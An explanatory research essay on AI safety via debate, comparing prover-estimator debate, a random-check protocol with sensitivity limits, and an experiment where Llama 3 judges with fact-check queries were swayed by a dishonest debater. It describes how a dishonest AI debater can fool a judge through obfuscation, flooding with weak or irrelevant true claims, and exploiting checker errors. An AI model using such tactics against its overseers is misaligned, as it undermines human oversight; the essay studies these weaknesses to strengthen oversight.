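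An earlier remedy required more detail from the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so they lose the main advantage of following a single line of argument.

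### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely the sub-claims are to be true, rather than find the false one.

Alice then says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and chooses a sub-claim for the next round. She gains points if his estimates for the sub-claims imply that his probability was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she predicted the wrong direction. She gains more when the gap is larger. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

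Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same again in the next round, it is off by 0.01. Alice can't profit from the false sub-claim because she doesn't know which one it is.

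Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using computation comparable to Alice's, can win on average when she is dishonest. But the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a hundred, so the guarantee is useful only if the rules cap how many sub-claims Alice can list per step.

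An honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims. Otherwise Bob can defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of the sub-claims. To argue that a program works, for example, Alice might provide enough tests that it is very likely to work even if Bob has doubts about each test. If she can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. Their July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of them found an error in the original proof.

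### Checking one item at random

Li and colleagues make stability the basis of a simpler method. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He picks an item to check at random.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority therefore supports it. A majority requires 50, so if Alice is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the claim and at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim. If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support it, one false item would be enough to reverse her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

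| Papers that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | False items if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Different papers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 1 | 2% | 48 |
| 55 | At least 6 | 11% | 21 |
| 60 | At least 11 | 18% | 14 |
| 66 | At least 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 99 | At least 50 | 51% | 5 |

Li and colleagues turn this into a debate with the following steps:

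1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, combines these answers. If the result doesn't match her claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more to the conclusion. Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way.
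4. After *d* rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Their measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. In its definition, an adversary randomly chooses which of Alice's answers to change. The changes must always reverse the conclusion, and the adversary keeps the maximum chance of changing any single answer as low as possible. The sensitivity is 1 divided by that maximum. If Alice says that two thirds of the items support a majority claim, the maximum is 1/4 and the sensitivity is 4. If her claim requires all of *n* sub-claims to be true, changing any one of them is enough, so the maximum is 1/*n* and the sensitivity is *n*.

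A false claim then has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to a false sub-claim in each round, so one debate of *d* rounds catches Alice with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 191 times raises it to 95%. Checking everything would be far more work, because *q* sub-claims at each step produce *q*^*d* items at the bottom, or 970,299 if *q* is 99 and there are three rounds.

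Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better under their assumptions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρ^*d*. In the example with 64, any method needs at least 58 judgements to be right at least 95% of the time.

The method works only if both sides agree on how the sub-claims combine and an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly. It treats human judgements as correct by definition and can use people only by asking them questions, without access to how they reach their answers. The proof that no method does better also requires every item at the bottom to be a different question. However, Bob never needs to know which sub-claim is false, and his strategy works against any dishonest Alice on every individual question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob has some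 strategy that works on average, and that strategy may depend on Alice's.

Real checkers make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which a person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure. Each additional check protects against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true items, ten checks reject a true claim 40% of the time, and 48 checks reject it 91% of the time. In the example with 66 papers, a judge could avoid most of these errors by tolerating a few failures, since a false claim would fail about a quarter of the checks. Tolerating failures wouldn't work with 50 papers, because a false claim may contain only one false item.

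### What random checks can do about a sum of weak arguments

A rule that adds up strengths combines many items into one verdict, so its sensitivity can be calculated in the same way. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacker of strength 0.8 and *n* supporters of strength 0.05 each. It passes a threshold of 0.5 when at least 17 supporters hold up. If it passes only because worthless supporters were counted, at least *n* − 16 of the *n* supporters must be worthless.

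With exactly 17 supporters, one worthless argument reverses the verdict, and the sensitivity is 17. If the limit is 4, Bob can object and Alice loses. She needs at least 22 supporters to pass the sensitivity test, and one random check would then expose a false verdict at least 27% of the time. With 100 supporters, that rises to at least 84%. Adding supporters therefore helps Alice pass the sensitivity test but makes a random check more likely to expose a false verdict, without adding to the judge's work.

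But this works only if a judge can recognize a worthless argument when examining it. Suppose all hundred supporting arguments are rated 0.05 but deserve 0.007. Their true total is 0.7, so the claim should stay below the threshold. Yet a judge who reads one argument could hardly tell 0.007 from 0.05. A sensitivity test can detect reliance on a few items, but it doesn't help people judge such small strengths more accurately.

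Overlap causes a similar difficulty, because a judge can recognise a reworded argument only by comparing it with the others, which means reading them all. A random check does help when many arguments rest on one false assumption, because almost any argument the judge picks will lead to that assumption.

Honest cases made up of many small pieces of evidence do much better under this method than under a fee or a low cap. A debater with a hundred sound, independent arguments passes the sensitivity test easily, and the judge has to read only a few of them.

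### When a few checks help the dishonest side

Choosing the checks at random may matter as much as the number of checks. In one experiment where the judge chose what to check, a few checks made its verdicts worse.

The experimenter created descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, with three statements each. One defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Both could read the description. The judge couldn't, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a particular statement, and that copy could reply yes, no or not addressed. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

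| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except with twenty queries, where there were only 39 debates. For the larger judge, one query raised dishonest wins from 6 to 28, which is hard to explain by chance. The smaller judge's increase from 59 to 68 could easily be chance, though the increase to 83 with two queries is less likely to be.

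The two judges tended to make different errors. In about 60% of the cases where queries turned the larger judge's correct verdict into a wrong one, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and been told it was false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that somebody had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the answer should have been "not addressed", but it was "no". A better fact-checker would prevent many of these errors.

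About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors happened when it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. Flooding could make this worse by giving the judge many such statements to check. The experiment didn't vary how many arguments the debaters made. Both judges are also old models, and current ones may be better at choosing what to check.

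Judges can also check less when they have someone to rely on. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's accuracy in three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the judge checked the proposed solution much less often after a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. The critic in those pairs was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions.

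The method of Li and colleagues leaves less to the judge's choice. The judge draws only from the sub-claims on which the conclusion depends, so a debater gains nothing by adding a true but irrelevant remark. One successful check doesn't show that the rest of the case is sound. At a sensitivity of 4, a false claim can still survive a single check three times out of four, so the judge has to keep drawing.
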